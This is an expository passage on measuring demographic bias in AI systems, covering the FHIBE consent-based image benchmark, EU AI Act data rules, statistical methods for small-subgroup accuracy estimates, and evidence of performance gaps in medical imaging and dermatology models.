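Annotators can label the traits they perceive in photographs of people. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark of people in images, uses trained annotators from several world regions to label perceived skin tone, hair type and age group. Perceived traits are reasonable for studying how a camera system responds to appearance, but less so for studying discrimination against an ethnic group, because its members may look very different from one another.

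Skin tone is hard to judge from a photograph because it changes with lighting and camera settings. A scale with more shades than the six-type Fitzpatrick scale can describe darker skin in more detail, but it also gives annotators more chances to disagree. It helps to record both the person's natural skin tone and the tone that appears in the photograph. If a model's errors correlate with apparent tone but not natural tone, the lighting is probably the cause.

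Software that counts people in web images can have the same biases it is used to measure. If a face detector finds 95% of light-skinned faces and 80% of dark-skinned ones, a collection with equal numbers of each will appear to be about 54% light-skinned. To catch such errors, someone has to check a sample by hand, including images in which the detector found nobody.

Asking people directly for demographic information avoids most of these errors, but *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) warns that collecting it routinely can invade privacy. It suggests that less sensitive questions may sometimes capture people's experience better.

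### The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark

The most thorough attempt to ask people directly is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in November 2025 with an article in *Nature*. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes the dataset's rules for consent, pay, self-reported information and withdrawal. Everyone identifiable in a photograph signed a consent form after Sony's contractors explained the risks, including deepfakes. The contractors had to pay each person at least the minimum wage where they lived. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry, and natural and apparent skin tone. They can withdraw at any time. Sony then has 30 days to handle the request, and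 it tells everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version. Withdrawal cannot undo publications or software that others have already derived from the data.

The photographs cost about $308,500. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, which brings the total to roughly $74 per published image. That figure excludes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At that price, a training set of a million images would cost $74 million, though some of these costs would not grow with the number of images.

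Even this dataset has selection bias. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test. Sony excluded residents of mainland China and countries under sanctions. It also excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, presumably because of those states' privacy laws. It aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too many young people and people of African or Asian ancestry, and too few older people. An equal split would have put only about 40 people in each group, so some groups probably have fewer than 30.

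*FHIBE*, an article by the project's leader, reports that models tended to perform better on younger people and people with lighter skin, although results varied by model and task. CLIP, the model behind the caption filter described earlier, misjudged people's gender based on hairstyle. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with rural settings and with crime. Both models were old by late 2025, so these findings are weak evidence about newer ones.

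The detailed labels can also point to possible causes that a count of women and men would not reveal. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her", partly because their hairstyles varied more, according to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*.

### Consent, exploitation and surveillance

Some critics object that calls for inclusion give companies a reason to collect more data about people who already have little power. The history of face datasets supports this objection. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes lack of consent as a widespread problem in face recognition, and notes that developers often treat a Creative Commons licence as permission for everything. Such a licence comes from the photographer, who may never have asked the people in the picture. IBM's collection of Flickr faces, a fairness project built after *Gender Shades*, has this fault.

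FHIBE shows that a company can get people's consent, pay them, and still build a useful test set. The pay may still be unfair, since the minimum wage is very low in some countries, and someone who needs the money may feel unable to refuse. Requiring consent also reduces coverage. Alice Xiang, who led the project, says in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that the team left out children to protect their privacy and rights, although including them would have made the data more diverse and useful. FHIBE therefore cannot be used to test how well a model works on children.

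A harder objection is that if police use face recognition to follow a minority, better accuracy on that minority makes the surveillance more effective. Obtaining consent for the training data does not resolve this, because the people under surveillance did not give it. But leaving a group out of the data does not stop police from using face recognition on its members. In the British tests, Black women had the most false matches, and the police were searching with that algorithm anyway. Testing on a group's faces is easier to defend than training on them, because a bad result can be a reason not to use the system.

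Sony's terms for its FHIBE dataset forbid training on it, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias, and forbid using it to evaluate law enforcement tools. The second rule prevents developers from using participants' images to improve police software, but it also prevents outsiders from using them to expose that software's errors.

### Datasheets and health data

FHIBE's exclusions are public because its makers published a datasheet. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018 as a standard list of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and processed it, and how others should use it. FHIBE's datasheet states that participants had to know English, which a table of ages and ancestries would not show.

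A datasheet can be wrong about what a dataset contains. One passage of FHIBE's datasheet lists gender identity and biological sex among the attributes that participants reported, but its table of labels has only pronouns, and Xiang told AIhub that the team collected neither of the other two. Checklists for judging documentation have a similar limit. *TEDI* (2025) checks, for instance, whether a dataset's documents mention that consent was voluntary and that workers were paid. A dataset can pass these checks even if its makers handled consent and payment badly.

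STANDING Together, an international project, has published voluntary recommendations for health data. The project asks the makers of a dataset to describe who is in it, how they defined the groups, and who may be missing or wrongly labelled. It asks developers who use the data to identify groups at risk of harm, compare performance across them, and report what they could not test.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published nonbinding draft guidance recommending that makers of medical AI products describe the demographic makeup of their data and report performance by subgroup.

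### What European law requires and allows

The European Union's AI Act goes further, at least on paper. Its Article 10 covers systems classed as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, policing and medicine. Training, validation and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Providers, the companies that develop or market these systems, must also look for harmful biases and gaps in the data. The Act sets no minimum count or ratio, so a provider could try to defend a proportional, balanced or covering dataset. Technical standards should eventually make these requirements more specific, but they are late, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the delay helped push back the Act's deadlines.

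Those duties do not yet apply as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system on the market by its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

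The amendment also changed the rules on sensitive data. European privacy law restricts the use of "special categories" of information, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation but not age or sex. Article 10(5) of the Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment replaced it with a broader Article 4a, which already applies and extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI. The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but lawmakers kept the requirement that the use be strictly necessary, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

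Several conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose.
- The organisation must secure the data, limit its reuse and control who sees it.
- No other party may receive or access it.
- The organisation must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records must explain why the use was strictly necessary.

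These rules protect the people in the data but make repeated testing harder. A company that deletes its ethnicity labels after correcting one version of a model may have to collect them again to test the next. The ban on access by others could also keep the labels from an independent auditor, who might have to send test software to the company and rely on the results it returns.

For systems outside the high-risk class, Article 4a permits a search for bias but does not require one. A company that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity can lawfully continue not to know how well its model works for each ethnic group.

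## Estimating accuracy for small subgroups

If a test set records which groups people belong to, a developer can calculate a model's accuracy for each subgroup. But many subgroups, especially those defined by several attributes, have too few cases for a reliable estimate. Some statistical methods can improve these estimates without new cases by using data from other groups, but only if the groups are similar enough.

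### Choices in a disaggregated evaluation

Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, list the decisions involved in designing an evaluation that reports results by group. One is whether to test for a suspected performance gap or look for unknown ones. A confirmatory evaluation starts from a stated hypothesis and has to account for everything else that affects performance. An exploratory evaluation doesn't need a hypothesis, but its findings still have to be tested later. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known evaluations exploratory.

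Factors other than group membership can affect accuracy, and accounting for them is difficult. When NIST tested face-recognition systems, the systems missed more true matches for Asian people than for Black or White people. NIST noted that the time between the paired photographs also differed between groups, which could explain the gap. An evaluator can hold such a factor constant, but this may hide a problem. For example, poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, and a test with only well-lit pictures would miss this. Testing every group under several kinds of lighting would reveal the problem, but would leave fewer test cases for each combination of group and lighting.

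The evaluator also chooses which part of the system to test. A system can identify only the faces it has detected, so a test that uses only detected faces leaves out the people the detector misses. The evaluator must also choose whether to report gaps as differences or ratios, which can move in opposite directions, as in the earlier face-matching example.

### How quickly test data run out

Crossing 2 sexes, 5 ethnic groups, 6 age bands and 3 regions gives 180 cells, so a test set of 5,000 cases averages about 28 per cell. In real data, the cells are uneven in size. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 are in the oldest age band, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. The sample has only 32 combinations of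 sex, age and ethnicity, but 8 of them contain fewer than 10 patients.

Suppose a model makes no errors on 30 cases from one cell. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{30}$, which is about 4% when $p$ is 10%. The highest error rate that would still give a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 9.5\%.$$

The perfect score is therefore evidence against error rates above about 10%, but a model with an 8% error rate would get the same score about one time in twelve.

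Comparing two groups takes many more cases. To distinguish error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For error rates of 5% and 10%, $n$ is about 435. Giving every one of the 180 cells that many cases would take 78,300. With 28 cases per group, the test would detect the difference only about 10% of the time.

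Very large gaps take far less data to detect. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 30% one takes about 35 cases per group, so a fairly small test set can reveal gaps like those in *Gender Shades*. Estimating sensitivity takes more data than estimating accuracy because only people with the disease count. If one patient in ten has it, a subgroup of 28 contains about three sick patients, and with three the measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

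### Repeated cases and multiple comparisons

These calculations assume independent cases. The speech-recognition study by Koenecke and colleagues matched 4,282 audio clips, but they came from only 105 speakers, or about 41 clips each. A system that struggles with one clip from a speaker will probably struggle with the others. If the error rates of a speaker's clips had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average would be about $1+40\times 0.2=9$ times as large as for independent clips, and the whole set would be worth about 480 of them. (Repeated pictures of the same volunteers widened the uncertainty in the police database test for the same reason.)

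When Herlihy and colleagues treated every clip as independent, the combination of race and gender seemed to affect error rates beyond the separate effects of each. The evidence for this extra effect disappeared when they first averaged each speaker's clips, though the separate effects remained. The extra effect may still exist, since 105 speakers are too few to rule it out.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a model works equally well for all 180 cells, testing each at the 5% level will flag about nine of them by chance. Even without formal tests, the best and worst results can be misleading. If every cell has 28 cases and a true error rate of 10%, about nine cells will show no errors, and the worst will more likely than not show at least eight, an apparent error rate of 29% or more. Worst-group accuracy calculated from small cells therefore tends to be too low.

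The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. With 180 tests, the significance level for each is about 0.03%. Detecting the difference between 5% and 10% error then takes about 1,110 cases per group instead of 435. A developer who chooses a few subgroups in advance loses less power, but may choose the wrong ones.

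When subgroups are small, a significance test can easily miss a large difference in accuracy. Suppose a model makes 2 errors on 28 cases from one group and 4 on 28 from another. The estimated gap in error rate is 7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points in the second group's favor to 23 in the first's, so the data are compatible with both no gap and a severe one. An evaluator who wants to show that two groups get similar accuracy should decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit.

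### Structured regression

An evaluator can reduce the effect of chance by moving each group's raw estimate towards a prediction based on other groups. A common rule gives the raw estimate the weight

$$\gamma=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d},$$

where $d$ is the sampling variance of the raw estimate and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the groups' true rates vary around their predictions. The prediction gets the remaining weight.

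Suppose a model errs on 5 of 25 cases (20%) in a group whose predicted error rate is 10%. The raw estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, and the true rates vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 3 points. The weight on the raw estimate is then $9/(9+36)=0.2$, and the combined estimate is 12%. If the same 20% came from 400 cases, the weight would be 0.8 and the combined estimate 18%.

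Pulling a small group's estimated error rate toward the overall rate reduces error on average, because extreme scores in small groups are often due to chance. But if the group's true error rate is 20% and the overall rate is much lower, this method makes a real failure look minor.

The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues is a more flexible version of this idea. Its inputs are the test results, each person's group attributes and, optionally, other information that might explain performance, such as the length of an audio clip. It has four steps:

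1. Calculate the raw result $Z_a$ for each subgroup $a$.
2. Describe each subgroup by a list of features $\phi^a$. These include one indicator for each attribute value (such as "woman"), one for the exact subgroup, and averages of the explanatory information.
3. Fit estimates of the form $\hat\mu_a=\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi^a$ by minimising
$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{\sigma^2}\left(\hat\mu_a-Z_a\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|,$$
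where $n_a$ is the subgroup's size and $\sigma^2$ here is the variance of a single case, which the method takes to be the same in every subgroup.
4. Choose the penalty $\lambda$ by repeatedly holding out part of the data and checking which value predicts it best.

The method returns the raw results when there is no penalty and gives every subgroup the same estimate when the penalty is very large. With a penalty in between, a subgroup's estimate depends partly on results for people who share some of its attributes. For example, the estimate for older Hispanic women also uses results for older women of other ethnicities.

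To test the method, the researchers trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 other admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true figure for every subgroup. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 from that population. The regression's estimates were much closer to the true figures than the raw estimates were, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Two older shrinkage methods were about as accurate, but they lack standard ways to calculate confidence intervals.

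The gain in certainty was more modest, with the regression's intervals at most about 20% narrower than the raw ones. Narrowing a raw interval by 20% takes about 1.6 times as many cases, so at best a cell of 28 becomes as informative as one of 44, which is still far below 435. Averaged over all subgroups, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But the method could still often be wrong about one unusual subgroup, where its assumption of similarity fails.

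Even with this method, the sample gave no clear evidence that the model missed returning patients more often in some groups than others. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the sample was too small and do not treat the result as evidence of equal performance. They tested the method on only two datasets, so its accuracy elsewhere is uncertain.

#### Synthetic test cases

Another way to borrow information is to generate artificial test cases. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, train a generative model on the real test set, use it to produce more cases from a small subgroup, and measure accuracy on those. For subgroups defined by two attributes, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 11.9 points, compared with 20.3 for estimates from the real cases alone.

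An average error of 12 points is still too large to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one. The artificial cases also contain no new observations. They rely on patterns learned from the whole test set, which may not hold in the subgroup. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail when a subgroup has only a few real cases.

### Prediction-powered smoothing

Sometimes a developer has many cases, such as a chatbot's conversations, but can grade only a few. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) combines a graded sample with easily obtained information about every case, such as a score from an AI judge. The sample must be a probability sample, in which every case had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

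The method first adjusts each group's average grade for the luck of the draw:

$$\hat\theta_i=\bar y_i+\lambda\left(\bar f_i^{\text{ all}}-\bar f_i^{\text{ sample}}\right).$$

Here $\bar y_i$ is the average grade in the sample, and the two $\bar f_i$ terms are the judge's average scores for all of the group's cases and for the sampled ones. The sample averages are weighted to correct for unequal chances of selection. The slope $\lambda$, estimated from the graded cases, measures how well the judge predicts the grades. Suppose the sampled conversations have an average grade of 70, and the judge's average score is 66 for those conversations but 62 for all of the group's conversations. The sample probably contains too many good conversations, so with a slope of 0.5, the estimate falls to 68.

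The second step moves each adjusted estimate towards a regression prediction, using the weight $\gamma$ from the earlier example. An extended version also uses a hierarchy of categories, so that the estimate for algebra questions depends more on results from other mathematics questions than on results from questions about following instructions.

Kawano and colleagues first tested the method on 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types, all of which Microsoft's phi-4 language model had already answered. They drew a 10% sample 100 times. Each sample had about 27 questions per type, nearly the same number as in the 180-cell example. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of the accuracy estimates in percentage points. The estimates in one column use each question's difficulty for earlier models as the easily obtained information, and those in the other use a single mathematics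 model's answers.

| Method | Using past difficulty | Using one model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Adjustment with the slope fixed at 1 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Adjustment with an estimated slope | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Adjustment and smoothing | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Adjustment and smoothing with categories | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Poor predictions can make the estimates worse if the method gives them full weight, as the second row shows. Smoothing towards a common average, with no other information, reduced the error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points, so most of the improvement came from useful information about the ungraded questions.

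The method has a gap that matters for small groups. If the model gets every sampled question in a category right, the estimated variance is zero. The researchers left such categories out of that round of results, even though a perfect score on 30 cases needs a careful interval.

#### The PRISM experiment and biased samples

The second test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 chatbot responses from 1 to 100. Each of the test's 63 groups paired one of 21 language models with one of 3 types of conversation, so the experiment does not show how well the method works for groups of people. With 10% of the ratings, or about 108 per group, the typical error was 2.5 points for the raw average and 1.5 for the best smoothed estimate. In the quarter of groups with the least precise raw averages, smoothing narrowed the intervals from 15 points to 7.

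The best estimate also used information about each response, including whether the user had preferred it to the alternatives. People gave the responses they preferred an average rating of 82 and the others 54, so preference was an unusually strong predictor of ratings, but many products do not collect it. With only the AI judge's scores, the error was 2.3 points, and adding categories reduced it to 1.9.

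Kawano and colleagues also used PRISM to argue for probability sampling. In practice, people often grade the conversations that someone complained about or flagged. To imitate this, they sampled rejected responses at nearly twice the rate of preferred ones and then analysed the sample as if it were random. The correlation between a response's rating and whether it was selected was only about 0.03, but the estimates stayed biased however many ratings they used, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

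The AI judge could not correct this bias because its scores barely reflected the difference that drove selection. It scored preferred responses about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while users rated them about 28 points higher. This is selection on the outcome, as in the earlier examples of medical records, and a developer cannot detect it from the graded cases alone. A developer who controls which cases people grade can avoid the problem by drawing them at random within each group.

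The amount of smoothing is another assumption. A developer without the true values can check it by holding out part of the sample, but the held-out averages are noisy. In PRISM, the chosen method's error estimated this way was four times its true size. After a correction that Kawano and colleagues derived, the estimate was 7% too high on average.

### Subgroup tests with meval

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) offers free software that handles some of these statistical problems for medical images. The user supplies a table of predictions, correct answers and attributes, then sets a minimum subgroup size and the number of attributes to combine. The software calculates each subgroup's results with confidence intervals and tests for gaps, but it does not borrow information between groups.

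The software compares each subgroup with people who differ on every attribute that defines it. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This takes far fewer tests than comparing every pair of subgroups. Each test shuffles the group labels many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one. The software then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a slightly less strict version of the Bonferroni correction.

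On skin images, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but AUROC did not. Sutariya and Petersen attribute the accuracy gaps mainly to differences in how common malignant lesions were. On chest X-rays, a model wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy at different rates in different racial groups, with no significant difference in AUROC. The ROC curves for Black and White patients were similar, but the shared decision threshold fell at a different point on each. An evaluator who looked only at AUROC would have missed this gap, which affects patients. The X-ray test set had only 1,757 images, so there may be smaller differences in AUROC that it could not detect.

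The minimum subgroup size prevents meaningless figures from reaching users, but it also leaves the smallest subgroups without a result. Comparing a subgroup with its opposite can also fail, because some patterns of error give both the same rate.

### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes models that treat groups equally when the groups are defined by a single attribute but unequally when they are defined by a combination of attributes. The table below gives invented false positive rates for one model on four groups of equal size.

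| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| White | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Both races | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Reports by sex or by race would show no gap, although Black men and White women have five times as many false positives as Black women and White men. The comparison in meval would also show no gap, since it treats White men as the opposite of Black women, and both have a rate of 4%, so someone would have to notice the pattern in the separate estimates. A regression that used only sex and race, without an indicator for each combination, would predict 12% for all four groups.

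Such gaps can arise unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes later experiments in which common fairness corrections often equalised results on single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

#### Searching for the worst subgroup

An auditor cannot demand equal error rates for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect model has a 100% error rate on the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to subgroups that a simple rule on protected attributes can define. They also weight each gap by the subgroup's size. For false positives, a subgroup $g$ passes if

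$$P(g,\,y=0)\times\left|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_g\right|\le\gamma,$$

where the first factor is the share of the population that belongs to $g$ and is truly negative, and $\gamma$ is now the largest violation the auditor allows.

If half the people in each cell of the table are truly negative, each cell has a violation of $0.125\times 0.08=0.01$. With a limit of 0.005, all four cells fail. But a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, half of it truly negative, would pass even with a false positive rate of 92%, because $0.005\times 0.80=0.004$. Some allowance for size is unavoidable, since tiny groups give unreliable estimates, but this rule gives the smallest groups very little protection. (Multicalibration makes a similar demand of a model's probabilities, asking for calibration in every subgroup.)

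To find the worst violation, the auditor trains a second model on the truly negative cases to predict, from the protected attributes alone, which ones the first model flagged. If its predictions are better than chance, the subgroup it picks out has an unusually high or low false positive rate, and the auditor then calculates that subgroup's violation. Because the search favours subgroups that look bad by chance, it's safer to measure the violation again on new cases.

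Kearns and colleagues also used the auditor during training, adding a penalty for each violation it found. They tested this on records of 1,994 American communities, training models to predict which had high violent crime and treating 18 attributes, such as racial makeup and income by race, as protected. The resulting models ranged from a 12% error rate with a worst detected violation of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with essentially no detected violation. Always predicting low crime gives an error rate of about 30%. They measured these results on the training records, so both error and unfairness could be higher in new communities.

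The number of subgroups grows much faster than the number of attributes. The 180-cell example has 503 subgroups if a definition can ignore some of the four attributes, and a computer can check them all quickly. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are about 3.5 billion, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. The amount of data needed to estimate all the violations grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, though, because the rule gives small groups so little weight.

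Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no fast algorithm can find a violation in every dataset that has one, even if the subgroups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Ordinary learning methods such as regression often succeed in practice, and anyone can check a subgroup these methods identify by counting its errors. If the methods find nothing, a badly served subgroup may still exist.

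## What a gap between groups shows: evidence from medical models

A real gap in error rates between two groups of patients can come from a flawed model, wrong labels, differences between the patients, or how they got into the test set. Researchers have measured many such gaps in medical models and disagree about what some of them mean.

### Underdiagnosis on chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on three American collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Together these contain 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They studied one output, "no finding", which means the model detected no disease, and defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of ill patients who get this label. If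 a hospital used such a model to decide whom to see first, those patients would wait longest.

Only MIMIC-CXR recorded race and insurance. In that dataset, underdiagnosis was more frequent for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data, but in the NIH collection the highest rates were among men and patients over 80. The NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its doctors are studying, and the NIH test set had few patients over 80.

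Groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, in which the model labelled healthy patients ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective bias, because a model that was simply less accurate for a group should make more errors of both kinds. Their reasoning rules out lower accuracy alone, but the same pattern would appear if the single decision threshold they used for everyone fell at a different point in each group's range of scores.

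In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a newer kind of model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without separate disease labels. They used the three American collections plus PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam.

CheXzero was compared with three radiologists on 666 of the CheXpert images. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for three conditions, which made it about as good as the radiologists or better. But its rate of missed cases differed more between men and women, between Black and White patients, and between age groups than the radiologists' average rate did.

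The design is good because the model and the radiologists read the same images, so differences between the patients affected both. But the sample is small. About 5% of CheXpert's images are of Black patients. If the 666 images in the sample have the same mix, about 36 are of Black patients and 15 of Black women, and only patients with the condition can count as missed cases. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-206}$ for one comparison between White men and Black women, but a sample this small cannot support a value that low. The p-value presumably comes from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as new data.

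The larger collections also showed gaps. In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. Of 48 findings in PadChest that the model detected reasonably well, 31 had rates of missed cases that differed by more than 5 points between the sexes, and 45 had rates that differed by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and the over-80s. The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes, but only 163 images showed one, so one of the two age groups may have had very few.

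Yang and colleagues suggest that these gaps may arise because the model encodes patients' sex, age and race. A simple classifier could use CheXzero's internal representation to identify women (AUROC 0.92), adults under 40 (0.94) and Black patients (0.78), while radiologists who tried to identify race from the X-rays did little better than chance. But a diagnosis may not depend on everything the representation contains, so this is only a possible cause.

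### Skin disease on darker skin

The main test set for skin tone is Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), which has 656 photographs of 570 patients from Stanford's clinics. A biopsy confirmed each diagnosis. In 2022 the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues used it to test three models. Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, give the AUROCs for the lightest and darkest skin on the Fitzpatrick scale:

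| Model | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

DeepDerm did no better than chance on the darkest skin, and none of the three models did well on the lightest skin either. With 656 images spread over three ranges of skin type, each figure could easily be off by 0.05 or more, but all three models had a gap in the same direction.

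Training data seem to be part of the cause. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, Daneshjou and colleagues narrowed the gap by training the models further on diverse images. They also found that the models did worse on uncommon diseases. If the photographs of dark skin include more of these diseases, part of the gap comes from disease rather than skin tone. DDI also includes only growths that a doctor chose to biopsy, so the comparison would be distorted if doctors needed stronger suspicion to biopsy one group than another.

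*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) measured the skin-tone gap again on DDI with newer models and found that it was small. In pooled analyses, the gap was a few hundredths of AUROC, compared with 0.09 to 0.15 in the table. The paper attributes the models' poor performance on new data more to the mix of diseases than to skin tone. But *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be lower on darker skin.

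A model can also do worst on the lightest skin. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports a test in which SkinGPT-R1's own developers compared it with two other models on a different set of photographs. MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med scored lowest on the darkest skin type (28.1% and 9.8%), while SkinGPT-R1 scored lowest on the lightest (41.4%).

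Shah and Agarwal tested four phone apps, including ChatGPT with the now outdated GPT-4o, on 102 of the DDI photographs. The apps named the right disease in 25% of attempts for the lightest skin and 18% for the darkest. That difference could be due to chance, since each skin-tone group had only 34 photographs. For users, it matters more that the apps classified only 47% of the cancers as malignant.

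### New hospitals and countries

A model's performance can also differ between places. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, the worldwide audit of 171 studies, compared the accuracy of models in clinical use with that of clinicians judging the same cases.

| Where the patients were | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Country or city where the model was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% |
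| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% |

The models were more accurate than clinicians on data from the places where the models were developed, but statistically indistinguishable from them on data from elsewhere. Clinicians' accuracy was nearly the same in both settings, so the cases elsewhere were probably not much harder, and the models' drop of almost 9 points was probably due to the change of place. This isn't certain, because the two rows come from different studies of different diseases.

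The audit describes the models' performance in under-represented populations as potentially non-inferior to clinicians'. This claim is too strong for the lower-middle-income countries, where the models were 5.5 points behind clinicians. The difference wasn't significant, but only about eight studies came from those countries. The audit's comparison by race is even weaker, because the audit inferred patients' race from their country when a study didn't report it.

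Clinics in different places often use different equipment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a model for detecting retinopathy, or damage to the retina. Its sensitivity was 87% in validation but between 60% and 80% in public clinics in northern India, where its false positive rate reached 86%. This was partly because the clinics used cameras that work without dilating the pupil and take poorer pictures. A comparison of the model's performance on Indian and American patients would show a large gap even if their eyes were identical.

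*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 skin-imaging competition had a balanced accuracy (average sensitivity across diagnoses) of 82.0% on familiar images but only 58.8% on more varied ones. The algorithm did especially poorly on diagnoses missing from the training data.

### The dispute over the underdiagnosis result

Counting published gaps does little to explain them. Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, reviewed 27 studies relevant to medical imaging in the United States and concluded that several found worse performance for minority patients, particularly Black and Hispanic ones. But many of the 27 did not measure a model's performance by race. For example, one was about waiting times in children's emergency departments and another was about who gets a prostate scan.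 The review also did not pool results, so it does not estimate how large or common the gaps are.

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, another review, sorted the sources of bias that studies describe. Unrepresentative data made up 38% of the instances and faulty labels 19%. These percentages reflect how often studies described each source, and the review warns against reading them as shares of the actual causes.

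The most detailed argument about causes concerns the chest X-ray result. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that the study's design could not show whether the models were biased. They point to three differences between the groups:

- The groups differ in size and age (population shift).
- Disease is more common in some groups than in others (prevalence shift). In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 have the "no finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40.
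- Doctors may miss disease more often in some groups, which makes those groups' labels less accurate (annotation shift).

A single threshold can produce unequal error rates under the first two, even if the same signs on an X-ray mean the same thing in every group. Developers can correct this gap by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds. Annotation shift is harder to correct because the model learns from wrong labels, and the best remedy is to label the images again.

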